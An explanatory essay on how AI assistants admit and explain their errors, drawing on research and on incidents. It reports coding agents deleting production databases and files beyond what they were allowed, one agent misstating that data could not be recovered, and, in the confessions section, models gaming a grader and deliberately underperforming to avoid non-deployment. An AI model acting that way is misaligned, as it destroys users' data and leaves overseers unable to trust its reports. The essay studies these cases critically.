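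Most of these tests also use a model that knows nothing about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and summarised each person in a memory profile, as many assistants now do. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more likely to give overly agreeable personal advice and Claude Sonnet 4 was 33% more likely, while GPT-5.1 showed no clear change. Giving overly agreeable advice is different from abandoning a fact, but if a profile increases both, tests without one understate how readily an assistant gives in to someone it has talked to for months.

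Developers can make models less sycophantic with a standing instruction to prioritise accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tested this in longer conversations with eight models. The instruction worked on all eight, but it also made seven of them cold towards the user significantly more often.

### Whether the model's explanation is true

People tend to prefer apologies that explain the error, so it matters whether the explanations are true. They may not be, because a model produces its explanation the same way it produced the error, by generating likely text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, repeats Sarkar's argument that the model has no information about its own earlier processing. If so, a coherent explanation can still give the wrong cause.

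Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge by having models predict their own behaviour. They tested twelve models and model settings on nine kinds of behaviour, including giving up a correct answer under pressure, which they measured separately for different exam subjects. They compared each model's predictions about itself with predictions that didn't depend on any self-knowledge. A correlation of 1 between predictions and behaviour would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that the predictions were useless.

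| Who or what the question was about | What the model saw | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| "Capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, describing themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves fitted it better than its own did. Models also put their rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer, its answer was 0% for every subject.

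An assistant that says "I often get older references wrong" may just be repeating what people generally say about chatbots. That can still help a student who didn't know that chatbots invent references, but it is much weaker evidence that this assistant is worse at old references than at new ones, or that it makes fewer mistakes than it did last month. A record of its actual errors would be better evidence, and the assistant doesn't have to be the one interpreting it. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's measured record to a different model, the second model predicted the first model's behaviour better than the first model did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19).

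*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examined how models explain their past choices, rather than how they predict future ones. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old had written about ice hockey tickets, so age stereotypes suggested the wrong matches. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked each model what had led to its choices.

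| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

(The first two columns cover only the sessions in which the models had no hints about the source of the answers.)

Lee points to DeepSeek V4, which was the most self-critical of the six models, the least accurate and the most confident. It also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. But a model that is wrong more often has more to explain, so comparing it with Claude Fable 5 doesn't show much. GPT-4o is a better comparison because the two were about equally bad at the task, yet one brought up stereotypes in most of its explanations and the other almost never did. A user who heard only the explanations would have thought the models were very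 different.

DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may well have been correct, since stereotyping would produce the mistakes it made. But anyone who had seen the true ages could have offered the same diagnosis, so it isn't evidence that the model had examined its own workings. Each session also started afresh, so the model had no chance to act on what it had said. With only three exam answers, the experiment shows that good self-criticism can accompany poor judgement, but not how often it does.

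Models can sometimes report accurately on how they make decisions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 characters, then compared how the models said they chose with how they had chosen. Partway through training, a large model scored 0.82 on its choices but only about 0.25 on the accuracy of its reports. After more training, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. It is therefore possible for an assistant to explain its error accurately. But a model can be good at a task before it can accurately describe how it does it, and a user can't tell which stage an assistant has reached.

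### Agents that deleted data

When an agent destroys data, investigators can compare its confession with logs and backups. News reports cover the dramatic cases, usually as told by the person who lost the data, so they can't show how often agents cause such losses or admit to them. But a single case can show that a fluent confession was wrong about something important.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live production database during a freeze on changes. The agent admitted this and said that it had panicked. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried and it worked. The agent had accurately admitted a deletion that Lemkin could see for himself, but misinformed him about whether he could recover the data, which he still needed to know. Nobody could check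 whether it had panicked, or what that would mean. Replit's chief executive also apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which protects users whatever the agent says afterwards.

Google's Gemini produced the most extreme apologies that summer. Anuraag Gupta asked its command-line coding tool to move some files to a new folder. The tool kept moving files although the folder apparently didn't exist, and Gupta later concluded that each file had overwritten the one before. Its apology read, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." Other users posted replies in which Gemini repeatedly called itself a disgrace, which a Google manager attributed to a looping bug. If he was right, the amount of self-criticism in those replies came from a fault in text generation and was unrelated to how bad the original mistake was.

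The best-documented case from 2026 involves PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. In April its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken.

The agent's list of the rules it had broken may have been accurate, but it covered only the agent's share of the blame. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, a short news item, reports that the agent had found an access token which allowed far more than the company realised. A press report in the AI Incident Database says that the cloud provider's system wiped the backups along with the database. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* puts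 part of the blame on the decision to give an agent access to live systems at all. Someone who relied only on the agent's list could leave both the token and the backups as they were.

Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that Crane blamed the companies behind the tools, while many people online blamed him. According to the news item, some details of what happened were reported by the chatbot itself, so this argument and the public account of the cause rely partly on the kind of self-explanation that the tests give reason to doubt. The item also reports that the data was eventually recovered.

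Three months later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The title gives the agent's report: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only part of the data. Here too the agent accepted all the blame, while Antipov's summary points to the consequences of giving it unlimited permissions.

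In September 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains how. The developer had asked the agent to rebuild a test copy of his project without touching the originals. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files, and when the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers. It deleted about 55,550 files, only some 7,300 of which it should have deleted. It also damaged the version history he would have needed to restore the rest.

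The agent then told him to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. The quoted words contain no regret, although the headline calls them an apology. The message was more useful than Gemini's remorse because it came without his asking and told him to stop working. Continuing to write to a disk can make deleted files harder to recover. The message also fits what the reports say happened, but those reports trace back to the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check the message against the full record.

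## How an honest assistant should respond to its own errors

Developers publish some of the instructions they give their models, so outsiders can compare how a company tells its model to respond to its own mistakes with what the evidence supports.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic publishes a version of the system prompt for its Claude apps, the text the model receives at the start of every conversation. The November entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) states that Claude should own its mistakes and work to fix them, with "accountability without self-abasement, excessive apology, self-critique, or surrender". Claude needn't apologise to a user who is unnecessarily rude, and it shouldn't become more submissive if the user turns abusive. If a user is unhappy, Claude can also mention the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback to Anthropic.

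This section of Claude's system prompt developed from a rule about rude users. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compares Anthropic's prompts from one model to the next. Willison (2025) reports that in November 2025 the prompt told Claude it could insist on kindness and needn't apologise to people who insulted it. A later prompt let Claude end an abusive conversation after one warning. The present wording replaced that in September 2026, and the stated reason is still that Claude deserves respect.

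Apologies to angry people also carry little information, which is another reason for the rule. In the tests by Alnasser and colleagues, models apologised nearly twice as often after strong objections as after mild ones, although the answers were equally good. But a rule about rudeness solves only part of this problem, since polite users can be wrong too. The section has no explicit instruction that Claude should not apologise for a correct answer, although the word "surrender" may cover it.

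The section also has no rule about pointing out an error the user hasn't noticed, naming other answers the same error may affect, explaining the cause, or stopping after several failed fixes. Anthropic may cover these elsewhere. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that updates to it don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. When Willison asked Claude about a rule that had disappeared from the prompt, Claude described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish.

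Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a rule closer to the student's problem. If Claude gives a web address, figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it should say so at the time, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. An assistant that followed this rule would have warned the student about the article on coffee and sleep before the student went looking for it. The Opus 5 prompt is two months newer but lacks this rule. Under that prompt, Claude should only admit when it isn't certain of something it recalls, and suggest web search.

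Under both prompts, Claude should not ask users to stay once they are ready to leave. According to a machine-written summary that Willison published, Fable 5.1's prompt no longer includes earlier bans on thanking users for reaching out and inviting them to keep talking. Neither prompt covers apologies that make users more likely to come back.

Anthropic also trains Claude on a longer document, the constitution it published in January 2026. Anthropic says the constitution explains the values it wants Claude to have and gives advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. An assistant faces that trade-off when it has to tell a student that four more references might be false.

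OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgement in situations the model's instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care, another of the values, includes following social norms and doing work people can rely on. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should also make errors and risks visible under a new section on human oversight. If that applies to ordinary chats, it would cover errors the user hasn't noticed.

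Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version of the Model Spec drops most of the old rules on style, and KIberblick adds that style should now depend more on what users like. User preference seems the right basis for how warmly a model apologises, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whether the model admits that its other references are unchecked, because some users would rather not hear that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the document much like its predecessor and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. A harder example would be an angry user disputing an answer that is probably correct.

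All of these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI itself acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Training a model to report its own failures

Training rewards a model for answers that look good, which can discourage it from admitting their flaws. To counter this, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

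A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a coding test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for the admission. In the economists' theory, apologies are believable because firms that apologise and then fail again face a penalty. OpenAI instead removes the penalty for admitting a failure.

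In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts are wrong, and it admits in its confession that it missed the target. OpenAI trained the model on tasks like this with a weak judge that the labels could fool. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

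Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use a calculation to show why a model that cheats might still admit it. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating has the higher expected reward. Lying about it afterward might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge that grades its confession. But an honest admission is easy to write and easy to check, so if the judge accepts it more than half the time, admitting the cheating has a higher expected reward than lying.

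OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its failures, or 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth.

In a follow-up comparison, training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken. One test seemed to show the opposite. The model read that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't mention this reason. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. For a user, though, they show that a true account of an error can leave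 out the reason for it.

Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, often because the model failed to recognise its mistake. A small-scale replication by abhishuoza, using a model of about 8 billion parameters, also found that honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work. This limits what confessions could do about false citations. A model that mistakes an invented article for a real one would not report it as false, though it could still list the reference as unverified.

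Confessions report failures without preventing them, and OpenAI presents them mainly as a monitoring tool. The model writes one only in response to a system message, so an ordinary user wouldn't see it. A company could use the confession when writing its reply to the user, so that the admission would come from an output that training doesn't reward for pleasing anyone. OpenAI reports no test of how users would respond.

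### Eight choices and the evidence for them

In the table, "partly tested" means researchers have tested something close to the choice, usually by asking people for ratings. "Inferred" means the choice follows from other findings, but none of the studies discussed so far tested it.

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Correct the error before expressing regret | Inferred |
| Name what was wrong and what else it may affect | Partly tested |
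| Apologise only if there was an error | Inferred |
| Match the tone to the harm | Partly tested |
| Promise only what the system can keep | Partly tested |
| Give a cause only if it is known | Inferred |
| Offer a way to check the new answer | Inferred |
| Stop after repeated failed fixes | Partly tested |

The argument for putting the correction before the apology is that readers can tell little from an apology about whether the answer has changed. A reader who sees "the mean is 12.167, not 11" knows immediately that it has. In *Who's Sorry Now*, the apology always came first, so the study can't show whether people would mind the reverse order.

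Naming the error has more support, because people mildly preferred apologies with an explanation, and the robot's warning that it might confuse sodas softened the later disappointment. Naming what else the error may affect, the second half of the advice, probably matters more to the student. It also requires little self-knowledge. Models predict their own behaviour poorly, so "I often get older references wrong" may only be a guess, but the model can check "The other four references also came from memory" by rereading the conversation.

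Before apologising, an assistant has to check whether it was wrong by going through the answer again, with working the user can follow. If one disputed answer in ten is wrong, and an assistant apologises for 80% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its correct ones (a likelihood ratio of 16), an apology raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 10% to 64%. If it were only 1.3 times as likely to apologise for a wrong answer as for a correct one, the chance would rise to only about 13%. Companies may feel little pressure to make assistants check first, since people in the accountant experiments barely marked down someone who had apologised for a mistake she hadn't made. Overcorrecting could also produce an assistant that defends its wrong answers.

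The evidence on tone is limited. People preferred the empathic apology only for the gendered career advice, where the harm was closer to an insult than to lost time. Even the philosophers who deny that chatbots can apologise accept that users could learn something from expressed regret if it varied with the harm. But the assistant usually doesn't know how much harm it has done. An invented reference wastes a few minutes if the student is still drafting, but does much more harm if the student has already submitted the essay. The assistant can judge the harm from what the user has told it, or ask.

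Whether an assistant can keep a promise depends partly on its settings. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 list Claude's memory as on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts and off by default for Team and Enterprise accounts. So "I'll remember that" could be true on a student's personal account but not on her work account. Willison quoted an earlier Claude prompt that had the model tell unhappy users it couldn't retain or learn from the conversation. The two newer prompts omit that sentence, although it would still be true in any chat without memory. Given the mixed results for broken promises, a narrow promise that the user can check seems safest, such as "I'll mark every reference I haven't looked up".

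The same test works for causes. An assistant can tell from the conversation that it ran no search, and can report that, but it can't tell whether it "panicked", as Replit's agent put it after deleting a database. But people went back to relying on an AI more readily when it gave them a cause, and most couldn't have told a true cause from an invented one. So an honest assistant that says "I don't know why" may lose some trust.

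Offering a way to check the new answer may do more good than any wording of the apology. In the earlier example, checking saved time only if more than one reference in twelve was false. If the assistant supplies a link that cuts each check from five minutes to one, checking saves time whenever more than one in sixty is false. Checking 100 references then takes 100 minutes, while a student would lose 300 minutes by trusting the better of the two assistants and 2,400 by trusting the worse one. She should therefore check everything whichever assistant she uses, so it matters much less whether an apology has made her trust it too much.

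The number of failed fixes to allow depends on the downside of another attempt. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the assistant can solve a problem and a 30% chance that it can't. If it can, each attempt works half the time. Each failure therefore makes it more likely that the assistant can't solve the problem at all.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the next one works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
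| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 11% |

If the student needs ten minutes to test each attempt and a librarian could solve the problem in an hour, another attempt is worth trying as long as its chance of working is above one in six, or about 17%. She should therefore go to the librarian after the third failure. If she could test an attempt in one minute, she should continue until the seventh failure. These numbers are invented, but with almost any numbers like these, ChatGPT should have stopped well before the end of the 91-turn conversation in which it apologised 15 times. The closest test is the comparison of chatbot recoveries, in which people ranked a handover to a human much higher when the second attempt failed.

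### Rewriting the reply about the false citation

Suppose that the student's assistant has no search tool in this chat and has already supplied four other references. The student reports that the article on coffee and sleep doesn't exist. A contrite reply might read:

> You're absolutely right, and I'm so sorry! I feel terrible that I wasted your time. That mistake is entirely my fault, and from now on I will check every reference. Here is a reliable source instead: the Sleep Institute's 2019 survey on coffee.

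The assistant has no grounds for calling the survey reliable, since it comes from the same place as the article. Without a search tool, it can't keep its promise. It also leaves out the fact that the student most needs, which is that the other four references are just as doubtful. An honest version might read:

> I suggest taking that reference out, because I wrote it from memory and have no record that the article exists. The other four references I gave you also came from memory, so each needs to be checked before you use it. I can't search from this chat, and another reference from memory could be just as wrong. Searching PubMed for "caffeine" and "sleep latency" should find real studies, and I can help you choose between them if you paste in the abstracts. I'm sorry about the time you lost.

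This reply doesn't confirm that the article is missing from every library, because the assistant has only the student's word for that. The only cause it gives is one that anyone can see from the conversation. It doesn't offer the survey. An assistant with a search tool should use it before replying and link to a record it has opened.

The honest version is about twice as long, which is a drawback. In *Who's Sorry Now*, people who rejected the explanatory apology complained most often about unnecessary information. If the reply had to be shorter, the assistant could cut the apology and the offer of help but keep the warning about the other four references.

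Now suppose that the student says any reference will do and asks for two more, and neither turns out to exist. After the third failure, the reply might be:

> You haven't been able to find three of the references I gave you, and without a search tool I can't tell whether another would be real, so I won't suggest one. If you haven't checked the other four I gave you earlier, I'd look them up before using them. A librarian can help you find a study on coffee and sleep. Starting a new chat with me won't help unless you turn on web search. I'm sorry this has taken so much of your time.

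The regret is slightly stronger here because the harm is greater, but it still takes up only one sentence. The reply also tells the student to stop using the assistant for references but gives no reason to stop using it for spelling, which usefully limits the damage to trust. If replies were compared by the messages users sent over the next week, this one would probably do worse than the contrite one.

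### Warmth or plain correction

Both honest replies include "I'm sorry", which a stricter designer would remove. One reason to keep it is that it may ease the user's frustration. In the 1999 experiment by Klein and colleagues, people played a dull game for longer after software had expressed sympathy, and a student who has calmed down may be better at checking references than one who is still angry. People also say sorry when they waste someone's time, so a reply that skips it can seem rude or suggest that the assistant hasn't understood the problem. Both companies' guidance tends to support keeping the apology, since Anthropic asks for a warm tone in its prompts and OpenAI, in its Spec, asks models to follow social norms.

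Warmth might also stop people from abandoning a useful tool after one error. People seem to give up on machines sooner than on human advisers, and this can be an overreaction. Suppose a student needs 100 references for an essay, and five of the 100 her assistant gives her are false. Giving up on the assistant and finding all 100 by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take her 1,500 minutes. She would spend only 575 if she checked the assistant's references, at five minutes each, and replaced the five false ones by hand.

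It is unclear whether an apology keeps users from leaving after an error. A simple apology failed to restore people's reliance on an AI's advice, and emailed apologies alone brought no more Uber riders back. To keep a student who has found made-up references, the assistant might do better to show her that 95 of its references were real.

The case for plain correction is that expressing remorse can raise trust without making the system more reliable, as apologies did among people who believed the warehouse robot could have feelings. First-person remorse encourages that belief. If the philosophers are right, it also expresses a feeling nobody has and draws attention away from the company that could offer a refund. The correction and the warning about the other references work just as well without remorse.

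Some of this disagreement goes away if we separate concern for the user from claims about the machine. "You lost an afternoon to this" acknowledges the harm without attributing any feeling to the assistant, whereas "I feel terrible" is only about the assistant. The empathic apologies in *Who's Sorry Now* combined a description of the harm with "I'm so sorry", so we don't know which part people liked. A study could easily test the two separately, and it might show that most of the benefit of warmth doesn't depend on expressing remorse. "I'm sorry" falls in between, since people also say it about things they didn't cause.

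Warmth makes most sense when the assistant is usually right, the user is upset and the error is obvious, as when a chatbot books the wrong time and then fixes it. It also suits errors that insult someone. Plain correction is better when errors are hard to spot, when a mistake could lose someone money or harm their health, and when the assistant has already failed several times. A coding agent that has just deleted files should begin by telling its user to stop working. Preferences also depend on what people want from a service, as the wrong-drink experiment found.

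Letting users choose the tone would respect these differences, and Claude's users can already enter tone preferences in their settings. But the choice should cover only tone, because the people who most enjoy a remorseful assistant may also be the most likely to trust it too much. Developers may find it hard to separate tone from accuracy. *FIGS* found that seven of eight models also became colder when told to put accuracy first.

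Users in a mental-health crisis may need a different response. In both of its prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to raise its concerns kindly and avoid going back over its own earlier behaviour when signs of such a problem emerge during a conversation. That is sensible if a long account of the assistant's failings would distress the person or turn the conversation towards the assistant. But if the assistant earlier stated the wrong dose of a medicine, the person still needs the right one, and the assistant should give it in a single plain sentence.
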